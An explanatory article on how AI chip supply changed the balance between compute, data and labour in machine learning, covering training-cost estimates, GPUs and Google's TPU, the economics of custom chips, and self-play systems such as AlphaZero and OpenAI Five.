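# Hardware supply and the shift from data toward compute in machine learning

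## Compute, data and the economics of substitution

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a mathematical procedure derives a program's behaviour from examples or trial and error, instead of a programmer writing it rule by rule. It requires compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, or the chips that supply it), data, and expert labour to design the system and prepare the other inputs. The mix of these inputs has changed several times since about 2009, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips. In some fields, such as board games, developers came to use compute to generate the training data. In language, developers with bigger computers wanted more text than before.

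Tim Hwang, who writes on technology policy, forecast in 2018 that computing power would replace data in some fields, which would benefit the firms with the most computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) credits Hwang as one of the first to point out how much compute would matter. Testing his forecast requires some knowledge of what machine learning chips do and how much it costs to use them.

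### Training, inference and the FLOP

Nearly every current AI system is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the parameters. For a language model, the computer runs a passage of text through the network to predict each next token (a short word or part of a word). It then compares the predictions with the actual tokens and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

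Inference means running the trained model with its parameters fixed. In the simplest arrangement, the computer makes one pass through the network for each token of the reply. One pass takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but a popular product requires an enormous number of passes, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference used most of the world's AI compute.

Almost all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A typical layer of the network takes in a list of numbers and, for each of its outputs, multiplies every input by a parameter and adds up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs therefore has a million parameters, and for each token it performs a million multiplications and about as many additions. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, so the layer performs about two FLOP per parameter per token.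 FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs in a second.

The multiplications within a layer do not wait on one another, which suits them to hardware that does many things at once. Four kinds of chip matter here:

- A CPU (central processing unit), the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer, has a modest number of cores that can each work through complicated instructions quickly.
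- A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units working side by side. Engineers first made it for images, and it is programmable enough to run almost any neural network.
- An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after it leaves the factory. That makes it adaptable, but usually slower than a chip with the same circuit built in for good.
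- A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), carries circuits for one kind of task and gains speed or economy by leaving out what the task does not need.

An "AI chip" is any processor built or adapted for this parallel arithmetic. The leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

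### What a training run costs

The usual estimate of training compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

**training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The forward pass, in which the text goes through the network, takes two of the six operations: one multiplication and one addition per parameter, as in the layer described above. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes the other four. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that it takes twice as many because the computer has to do two calculations for each layer. It finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, and it uses the second result to work out the changes to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the layer's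 forward pass.

Under the rule, tokens count every time they pass through the network, so reading the same text twice doubles the token count. In a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only a few of many sub-networks, only the parameters used for each token are counted. This can make a large difference, as the example below shows.

The rule is rough and leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the passage. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, gives 5 to 8 as the usual range for the multiplier. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 12 to 20 percent above the rule's estimate for three of Meta's Llama 2 models. Errors of that size hardly matter when estimating who can afford what.

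Few companies publish enough to calculate the cost of a large training run from the formula. The AI company Reflection did so in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts language model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active for each token. Its pretraining, the long first stage on general text and code, used 23.8 trillion tokens and 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips.

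| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion | 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One chip for one hour at peak speed | 2,250 trillion FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Chip-hours at peak speed | 3.34 × 10²⁴ ÷ 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | about 413,000 |
| Chip-hours at 18% of peak | 413,000 ÷ 0.18 | about 2.3 million |
| Allowing for lost time | 2.3 million ÷ 0.77 | about 3.0 million |
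| Chip-hours actually occupied | 6,144 chips × 21.9 days × 24 | about 3.2 million |

The 18 percent is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into the model, averaged over the run. The 77 percent is the share of the time that produced lasting progress; crashes, restarts and other uses of the cluster took the rest. With both corrections, the rule's estimate is within 10 percent of the real figure. It is about as accurate for a run hundreds of times smaller. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a model of 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, with each chip sustaining 415 trillion FLOP/s. The rule gives about 6,000 chip-hours, and the researchers recorded 6,300.

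*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the November median price for the B300, the GPU in these machines, at $5.02 an hour reserved in advance and $9.32 on demand. At those rates, the chip-hours for Beam's pretraining would cost about $16 million reserved or $30 million on demand. Reflection's bill was probably different, since the index covers posted prices and a customer for 6,000 chips would negotiate. These estimates also exclude experiments, later stages of training, and salaries.

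Utilisation affects the training bill as much as price does. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind its database of models, treats 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, well above Beam's 18 percent. At 36 percent, the same training would have needed about half the chip-hours. The number of active parameters matters as much. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters in total, a fifth fewer than Beam, of which only 13 billion are active. For its 17 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two-fifths of Beam's compute.

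### Arithmetic speed and memory speed

Chips fall so far short of their peak partly because they have to fetch numbers before multiplying them. The parameters sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory packaged with the chip, and either the fetching or the arithmetic can be the slower part. *All About Rooflines*, from *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), a textbook by engineers at Google DeepMind, lists Nvidia's H100 at about 989 trillion FLOP/s, with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the chip can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

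When a model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each runs on one such chip for one user, the chip must read all 60 billion bytes to produce each new token. Reading them takes 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes 0.06 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time, so a chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would produce tokens no faster.

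The solution is to process many tokens each time the parameters are read from memory, so that one read serves all of them. How To Scale Your Model puts the break-even at around 300 tokens for this chip. Training easily exceeds that number, because the text already exists and the computer can process thousands of tokens together. During inference, the model generates its reply one token at a time, so an operator has to batch many users' requests, and even then memory is often the limit. The links between chips also constrain large models, because no single chip holds the whole network.

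The standard measure of how cheap compute has become is price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. It tracks the cost of work limited by arithmetic speed, but it can overstate a chip's value when the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements when each is useful only with the other. Suppose a developer has 10 units of data and 10 of compute, and the price of compute halves, so the same money buys 20 units. If the two inputs are perfect substitutes, the result depends on their sum, which rises from 20 to 30. If they are perfect complements, it depends on the smaller amount, which is still 10, so the extra compute adds nothing.

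| Data | Compute | Result if substitutes | Result if complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

If compute and data are substitutes, the developer could now discard all the data and do as well as before, but if they are complements, the extra compute achieves nothing until the developer finds 10 more units of data. A fall in the price of compute therefore reduces the demand for data in the first case and raises it in the second.

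In language models, data and compute fall between these extremes, nearer to complements. Kaplan and colleagues found that error falls predictably when the model and its data grow together, and that returns diminish when either stays fixed. They estimated that a model eight times larger needed about five times the data to avoid a penalty, which by the rule of six means about forty times the compute. Later work put the need for data higher. Every extra token also takes compute to process, so a firm with a vast archive and few chips cannot use most of it.

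Beam shows compute both substituting for data and complementing it. Reflection's 23.8 trillion training tokens came from 13.7 trillion distinct ones, with code repeated 2.3 times on average and English web text 1.5 times. Repeating data this way uses compute to make up for a shortage of fresh data of the same quality. After pretraining came reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a reward determines how its parameters change. This stage occupied about 10,500 chips for some four weeks, or roughly 7 million chip-hours, more than twice what pretraining took. Around four-fifths of those chips ran the model to produce over 100 million attempts at tasks, which served as training data. Producing that data also required tasks worth attempting and ways to mark the answers, which Reflection had assembled and which more chips alone could not replace.

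Much of that assembling is expert labour, the third input. Sastry and colleagues list the technical inputs as data, algorithms and compute, with people necessary to all of them. Because experts create the algorithms, labour can stand for algorithms here. Their example of progress through labour alone is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose inventors used about as much data and compute as others already had.

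Reflection measures the value of such ideas in FLOP. Its researchers train a series of small models with and without a proposed change, then calculate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new recipe's error. A ratio of 1.2 means the change is worth as much as a fifth more chips, and they treat any gain under 5 percent as noise. Engineering improvements also save compute. Replacing one software routine shortened each step of Beam's pretraining by 10 percent, and a tenth of that run's chip-hours costs about $1.6 million at Sarı's reserved price.

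Labour can also complement compute, since people have to keep thousands of chips working. Beam's pretraining recovered from 103 interruptions and typically lost about an hour per restart. But most of the money goes to compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist.

Cheaper compute reduces the need for data when one can substitute for the other, which lets a firm with many chips but no data of its own enter a field that data owners used to control. If the two are complements, cheaper compute makes those owners' data more valuable instead. A lower price per operation increases what small and large budgets can buy by the same proportion. It favours the largest buyers only if results keep improving with every further increase in compute, because then whoever can pay for the most stays ahead.

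## 2009–2017: From graphics chips to chips built for neural networks

### Training on graphics cards

In the late 2000s most researchers trained neural networks on CPUs, and training a large one could take weeks. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) studied deep belief networks, an early many-layered design that learns from unlabelled examples one layer at a time. They listed four recent ones with between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and set out to train one with 100 million.

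Their GPU was an Nvidia GeForce GTX 280, a desktop graphics card with 240 small cores and 1 GB of memory. They compared it with a dual-core CPU running well-optimised software by timing how long each took to train a single layer on a million examples.

| Layer (inputs × outputs) | Parameters | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
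| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

The GPU's speed-up was greatest on the large layers, because a large matrix gives the cores more independent work. The speed-up was only about tenfold on a design that used many small matrices instead of one large one.

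The researchers also had to reorganise the training program, because moving data onto the card was slow. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic took only half a percent of that time. Their program kept all the parameters in the card's memory throughout training and sent over the examples in large batches. A four-layer network with about 100 million parameters then took around a day to train instead of several weeks.

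AlexNet's win in a 2012 image-recognition contest convinced the wider field. The contest was based on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that online workers had labelled. Entrants had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and a program made an error when the right label was not among its five best guesses. Hwang recounts in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that no team got its error rate below 25 percent in 2010 or 2011. In 2012, AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

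In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017, a reprint of their original paper) describe a network with 60 million parameters and eight learned layers. They trained it on 1.2 million pictures in five to six days, using two GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 GB of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so they put half on each.

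An organisation that owned enough CPUs could train at this scale. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognise cats, and a project a year later that did the same job with a small number of GPUs. The later project's paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, calls the first approach "scaling out" and the second "scaling up". Graphics cards let a university group attempt what had required a data centre, but they did not reduce the need for data. AlexNet depended on more than a million labelled pictures, which faster chips made more useful.

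### How the first TPU works

Google had considered putting special chips in its data centres since 2006, but had always concluded that the few programs that could use them could run on spare CPUs for almost nothing. That changed in 2013 with a projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would require Google to double its data centres (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Google set out to build a custom chip for inference with ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU, and kept buying GPUs for training. The team designed and built the chip, called the TPU, and had it running in data centres within 15 months.

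The first saving came from using shorter numbers. Networks of the time usually trained with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent very small changes. After training, software can round each parameter to one of the 256 values that fit in 8 bits, usually with little loss of accuracy. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that multiplying 8-bit integers takes a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, and that adding them takes 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area. Because the circuits are smaller, many more arithmetic units fit on one chip.

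The TPU arranges those units in a grid called a systolic array. Each unit holds one parameter. Inputs enter from the left and move one unit to the right at each tick of the chip's clock, while running sums move down. The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* explains the idea with a two-by-two grid. Suppose the left column holds the parameters 1 and 2, the right column holds 3 and 4, and the inputs are 5 for the top row and 6 for the bottom row.

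| Tick | Calculation | Finished output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left: 5 × 1 = 5 | |
| 2 | Bottom left: 5 + 6 × 2 = 17; top right: 5 × 3 = 15 | 17 |
| 3 | Bottom right: 15 + 6 × 4 = 39 | 39 |

The 6 enters one tick after the 5 so that it meets the running sum coming down. The next pair of inputs can follow one tick behind, so all the units soon have work at every tick.

The real grid is 256 by 256, or 65,536 units. Each unit does one multiplication and one addition per tick. At 700 million ticks a second, the grid peaks at 92 trillion operations a second. Its main advantage is that the chip reads each input from memory once and uses it 256 times as it moves across the grid. This saves energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than the arithmetic does.

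The TPU has 28 MiB (about 29 million bytes) of memory on the chip. Of this, 24 MiB holds the inputs and outputs of the layers, so the results of one layer can go into the next without leaving the chip. The other 4 MiB collects the sums that come out of the grid. There are too many parameters to keep on the chip, so they are stored in a separate 8 GiB memory. The TPU loads them in blocks of 65,536, fetching the next block while it uses the current one.

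The designers also left out most of the control machinery of a CPU or GPU. A CPU keeps recently used data in caches in case the program needs it again, predicts which instruction will come next, and reorders instructions to avoid delays. A neural network's calculations follow a fixed order, so software can schedule the data and instructions in advance. The TPU has about a dozen instructions, which an ordinary CPU sends to it. The five main ones fetch the inputs, fetch the parameters, multiply, apply the simple function that follows each layer, and return the results. Control circuits take up 2 percent of the chip.

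Leaving out this machinery also made response times predictable. The developers of one Google service wanted 99 percent of requests answered within 7 milliseconds. Larger batches take longer to finish, so Nvidia's K80 GPU could meet the limit only with batches of 16 requests, which gave 37 percent of its best throughput on the service's neural network. The TPU could meet it with batches of 200, which gave 80 percent of its own best throughput.

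### Google's measurements and Nvidia's reply

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six networks that accounted for 95 percent of the inference in Google's data centres. They compared it with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and with one of the two processors on a K80 card, both of which Google was using in 2015.

| | K80 against CPU | TPU against CPU | TPU against K80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, geometric mean of the six | 1.1 | 14.5 | 13.2 |
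| Speed, weighted by use at Google | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| Performance per watt, whole server | 1.2–2.1 | 17–34 | 14–16 |
| Performance per watt, without the host CPU | 1.7–2.9 | 41–83 | 25–29 |

The TPU's speed advantage varied widely between networks. It was 71 times as fast as the CPU on an image-recognition network with 89 layers, but only 1.2 times as fast on one of the networks for sequences such as text. The reason is the memory limit that also affects modern chips. To keep its grid busy, the TPU had to perform about 1,350 operations for every byte of parameters it fetched, and the sequence networks required fewer than 100. Memory speed limited four of the six networks. Google's engineers calculated that giving the TPU the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled its speed, while a faster clock would have made almost no difference.

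Nvidia objected that the K80 was an old chip. In The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for accelerated computing, said that engineers had designed the K80's architecture in 2009 for scientific computing, before deep learning on GPUs became popular. Nvidia's P40, from 2016, could do 8-bit arithmetic, which the K80 could not. By Nvidia's own figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU*, the P40 was up to 26 times as fast as the K80 at inference and about twice as fast as the TPU. The P40 also had ten times the TPU's memory bandwidth and could train networks as well as run them.

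The objection has some force, because part of the TPU's lead came from 8-bit numbers, which any chip designer could adopt. Google's engineers reported that one network ran about 3.5 times as fast on the CPU when they rewrote it to use 8-bit numbers. If every network had gained as much, the TPU's highest figures in the table, 41 to 83 times the CPU's performance per watt, would have fallen to between 12 and 24. The engineers replied that the P40 did not exist when Google deployed the TPU in 2015, and that nobody outside Nvidia knew how much of its peak speed the P40 would keep under a 7-millisecond limit.

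Even on Nvidia's figures, the TPU was more power-efficient. The P40 was rated at 250 watts and the TPU at 75, so at twice the TPU's speed the P40 would do only about 60 percent as much inference per watt. The P40 could cost more than $5,000, while Google did not disclose what a TPU cost. It seems that Google's design was much better than the GPUs the company could buy in 2015, and that Nvidia closed a large part of the gap within about a year and a half by adding features for neural networks.

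### Flexibility, and when a custom chip pays

Hwang describes an inverse relationship between performance and flexibility. The first TPU was flexible enough to run quite different networks, and programmers could use the same software they used for GPUs. But it could not do the floating-point arithmetic that training used at the time, and it ran at a quarter of its full speed when both the inputs and the parameters were 16-bit numbers.

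FPGAs, whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure, fall between graphics chips and chips built for neural networks. Microsoft's Catapult project put them in data centres in 2015, the same year as the TPU. Microsoft chose FPGAs over GPUs because they used less power and because it doubted that GPUs would respond quickly enough. It could also reuse them for web search, compression or network traffic if neural networks needed less capacity than expected.

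| | K80 (one of two processors) | Catapult FPGA | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add units | 2,496 (32-bit) | 3,926 (18-bit) | 65,536 (8-bit) |
| Clock speed | 560 MHz | 200 MHz | 700 MHz |
| Peak operations per second | 2.8 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 92 trillion |
| On-chip memory | 8 MiB | 5 MiB | 28 MiB |
| Memory bandwidth | 160 GB/s | 11 GB/s | 34 GB/s |
| Power in use | 98 watts | 25 watts | 40 watts |

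On image-recognition networks, Catapult ran 2.3 times as fast as a 16-core server. The TPU ran its own image-recognition networks 40 to 70 times as fast as a somewhat better server, though Jouppi and colleagues warn that the two tests are not directly comparable. Catapult was also harder to program. To get its best speed, engineers had to write long circuit descriptions in a hardware language, while TPU users wrote short programs. Google's own project had begun with FPGAs, but the team dropped them because GPUs were faster.

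Whether it is worth going all the way to a custom chip depends mainly on how many the buyer needs. Designing a chip costs a fixed amount, F, however many copies the factory makes. If each copy saves the buyer s dollars compared with buying a GPU for the same work, then n copies save n × s, and the project pays for itself when:

**n > F ÷ s**

Hooker says a next-generation chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Suppose the design costs $50 million, a GPU costs $5,000, and a custom chip that does the same work costs $3,000 to make and install. Each custom chip saves $2,000, so it takes 25,000 chips to recover the design cost.

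| Chips needed | Design cost per chip | Full cost per custom chip | Gain or loss against GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $53,000 | −$48 million |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 | −$30 million |
| 25,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | $500 | $3,500 | +$150 million |

With Hooker's range for F, the break-even point lies between 15,000 and 40,000 chips. A university that needs 1,000 would pay more than ten times the price of a GPU for each chip, however good the design. A company that may have to double its data centres could need enough chips to break even. An FPGA avoids most of the fixed cost, because its maker has already spread that cost over many customers, but it saves much less per chip than a custom design.

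The saving shrinks when the competing GPU improves. If Nvidia's next product cut the saving to $500 a chip, the buyer would need 100,000 chips to break even. Hooker explains that specialised chips were scarce before the 2010s because general-purpose processors improved so quickly that a custom design could be obsolete soon after it was ready. She also cites an estimate that a chip is economically viable only if its use lasts more than three years, so a company has to be confident that people will still be running the same kind of program by then.

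### Do chips decide which ideas succeed?

Hooker argues that the available hardware affects the direction of research as well as its cost. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main historical example is the neural network. She dates backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass in training, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. She dates deep networks for images to the 1980s. Most of the pieces were therefore available decades before AlexNet. But CPUs handled matrix multiplication badly, because all the data had to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. The popular programming languages of AI research, LISP and Prolog, suited systems based on logical rules, as did most of the specialized AI computers that companies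 built in the 1980s. Hooker calls it a fluke that video games created a mass market for a chip that suited neural networks.

Earlier neural-network chips fit the break-even calculation. Jouppi and colleagues describe one from 1995 that trained speech-recognition networks 20 times as fast as a workstation of the time, and whose makers deployed 25 machines. Without consumer sales to spread the design cost over, such projects could not keep up with ordinary processors.

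Hooker expects specialised chips to make the problem worse. Her example is the capsule network, a 2017 design for image recognition. In an ordinary network, each unit outputs one number. A capsule outputs a group of numbers, which can describe an object's position and angle as well as whether it is present. The network decides where to send each capsule's output by checking how well it agrees with the others. Supporters hoped capsule networks would recognise objects from unfamiliar viewpoints. Their arithmetic involves many small matrices instead of a few large ones.

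Hooker takes the example from Barham and Isard's *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). They had found in their own research that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on GPUs and TPUs. Much of the trouble was in the software. Engineers tune a small set of routines by hand for each chip, and a new operation has to either fit those routines or do without them. The best workaround they found was to rearrange the capsule calculation into operations the software already supported, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than necessary. Tools that write new routines automatically were unreliable. In a test on an ordinary image operation, one tool searched for an hour and produced code eight times slower than it should have been. Barham and Isard conclude that engineers were getting better at running five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder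 to try.

Capsule networks may also have failed because of their design. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, compared the two designs component by component and rejected the common belief that capsules handle altered images better. If they are right, capsule networks would have failed even with better chips. The example still shows that testing an unusual idea took a lot of resources, but it does not establish that a good idea lost.

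Others reply that chips follow successful methods. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language research, points out that researchers can influence hardware design, and recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available, to help create a market for them. The TPU supports this view, since Google built it after speech-recognition networks had proved useful. In *CapsAcc*, Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique described a chip design even for capsule networks. Hooker accepts that hardware was "catching up" with machine learning, for instance by adding support for networks in which many parameters are zero.

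But much of her argument still holds despite this reply. Chip designers turned to neural networks only after those networks had succeeded on GPUs, which suited their arithmetic. If an idea runs badly on existing chips, researchers can't show in the same way that it works, and without that evidence few companies will spend tens of millions of dollars on a chip for it. CapsAcc was designed for inference, so it would not have helped a researcher train a capsule network to find out whether it worked.

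Nobody knows how many good ideas have been lost this way, and Hooker concedes that history can't be rerun with different chips. Her strongest case is the long neglect of neural networks, but a lack of data also helps explain it, since the web had not yet supplied millions of pictures to train on. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends her concern to language models, where chips tuned for the Transformer could discourage work on alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it one token at a time.

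### Specialised units inside a GPU

In May 2017, a month after Google published its TPU results, Nvidia announced a GPU architecture called Volta. Its first chip, the V100, contained a new kind of circuit, the tensor core, alongside the ordinary GPU cores. FedScoop's *The Era of AI Computing*, an essay from Nvidia, describes a new instruction that operates on four-by-four matrices. Multiplying two such matrices takes 64 multiplications, which would otherwise need separate instructions or one for each small group. The tensor core does them together, which reduces the time and energy used to handle instructions, much as the TPU's grid does.

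Nvidia gave the V100's peak as 120 trillion FLOP/s, ten times the P40's figure for 32-bit numbers, although part of the increase came from multiplying numbers with fewer bits. The chip kept its ordinary cores, so it could still train networks, run scientific simulations and execute any other GPU program. Google, meanwhile, was making its chips more flexible. Its second TPU, announced that month, could train networks as well as run them.

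Because Nvidia put the specialised circuit inside a general product, it could spread the design cost over all its customers, and a laboratory that needed ten chips got much of the benefit of custom hardware without buying 25,000. Only work that consisted mostly of matrix multiplication benefited. A program that could not use the tensor cores ran at the speed of the ordinary cores, which left unusual designs such as capsule networks further behind.

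## 2016–2019: Self-play and simulation produce training data from compute

In board games, faster chips let researchers stop using human examples altogether.

### From human games to self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, each trying to surround more of it than the other. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that no scientist found good rules of thumb for Go. Programs had to learn from recorded games or from self-play, in which a system generates its own training data by playing against copies of itself.

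AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first studied 30 million moves by expert players, according to the World Economic Forum (2017), and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, Discover reported.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0 (*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017)). AlphaGo Zero played the match on one machine with 4 TPUs, while the older program used 48 TPUs spread over many machines. Training took far more hardware than playing.

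The match shows that a program could reach this level without any human games. It does not isolate the effect of dropping them, because DeepMind changed the design at the same time. AlphaGo Zero used a single network to choose moves and predict the winner, whereas AlphaGo had used several.

### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind then simplified the method and applied it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, call the result AlphaZero. It repeats the following loop:

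1. The network takes in a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each legal move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. A tree search tests those suggestions by playing out 800 short lines of moves from the position. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. At the end of each line the network judges the new position, and the search adds that judgement to the average for every move on the way there.
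3. The search converts the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, **π**. The program picks its move from these, and does the same for the other side until the game ends.
4. The rules give the result, z: −1, 0 or +1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves closer to **π** and v moves closer to z. The next games use the adjusted network.

The loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce, is:

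**loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²**

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The last is a small penalty on large values of the network's parameters, θ, which helps keep the network from fitting chance details of particular games.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network prefers A, but the search visits B most often, and the player to move goes on to win, so z = 1. Leaving out the small penalty, the loss before and after some training would be:

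| | Move A | Move B | Move C | Predicted result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search visits (of 800) | 160 | 560 | 80 | | |
| Search probabilities, π | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | | |
| Network before training | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.81 + 1.14 = 1.95 |
| Network after training | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.36 + 0.83 = 1.19 |

The network now suggests B without any search. In similar positions, the search then starts from this better suggestion and can use its 800 lines to examine finer differences between moves.

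AlphaZero's search used compute to produce training data. In AlphaGo's first stage of training, the label for each position was the move an expert had chosen. AlphaZero instead labelled each position with the outcome of a search, which took hundreds of passes through the network, and the result of the game, which followed from the rules. Early on, when both sides played at random, the network mostly learned from the results to judge positions close to the end of the game. The search could then use those judgements to evaluate earlier positions.

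### What the games cost

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, with almost identical settings. They tested the copies against the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and in Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
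| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (AlphaGo version that beat Lee) |
| Match of 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |

DeepMind achieved these short times by using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. The first-generation chips could not train a network, but they could produce the training data because playing a game only requires inference.

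Dividing the chip time by the number of games gives an average of about 29 seconds on one TPU for a game of Go and under 4 seconds for a game of chess. The training run used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions from these games, or 2.9 billion positions in all, nearly a hundred times the number of human moves used to train AlphaGo. Generating the Go games on the four TPUs that ran the finished program would have taken almost five years.

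In the chess match, each side had one minute per move, and Stockfish had 1 GB of memory to store positions it had already analysed. DeepMind (2018) later reported a longer match under conditions closer to those of a computer-chess championship, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, so its lead did not depend on the original time limit.

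AlphaZero also replaced expert labour. Stockfish evaluated positions with features that people had designed and tuned over many years, and used a library of openings and a table of solved endgames. AlphaZero used none of these. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but compensated by focusing its search on more promising moves.

People still supplied the rules, which the search used to determine the position after each move and to score finished games. They also chose a network whose structure matched the grid of a board, and ended chess and shogi games that ran too long. None of this was secret or expensive. A rival laboratory could repeat the work without an archive of games, but it needed thousands of chips or a lot of time.

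### Video games

OpenAI, then best known for its reinforcement learning research, tried self-play on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map in real time. Unlike chess and Go players, who take turns and see the whole board, Dota 2 teams act simultaneously and see only the parts of the map near their own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a match lasts about 45 minutes and requires some 20,000 decisions, each among thousands of possible actions.

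OpenAI Five used reinforcement learning without tree search. It played 80 percent of its games against its latest version and the other 20 percent against older versions. Practising against older versions helps prevent a system from forgetting how to beat earlier strategies as it learns to beat its current self.

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days spread over ten months, with up to 1,536 GPUs updating the network and other machines running the games. In that time it played the equivalent of 40,000 years of games. Training used about 770 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is about a fiftieth of the compute used to pretrain Beam.

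In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. Twenty-nine teams beat it, but it won 99.4 percent of the 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that its human opponents abandoned.

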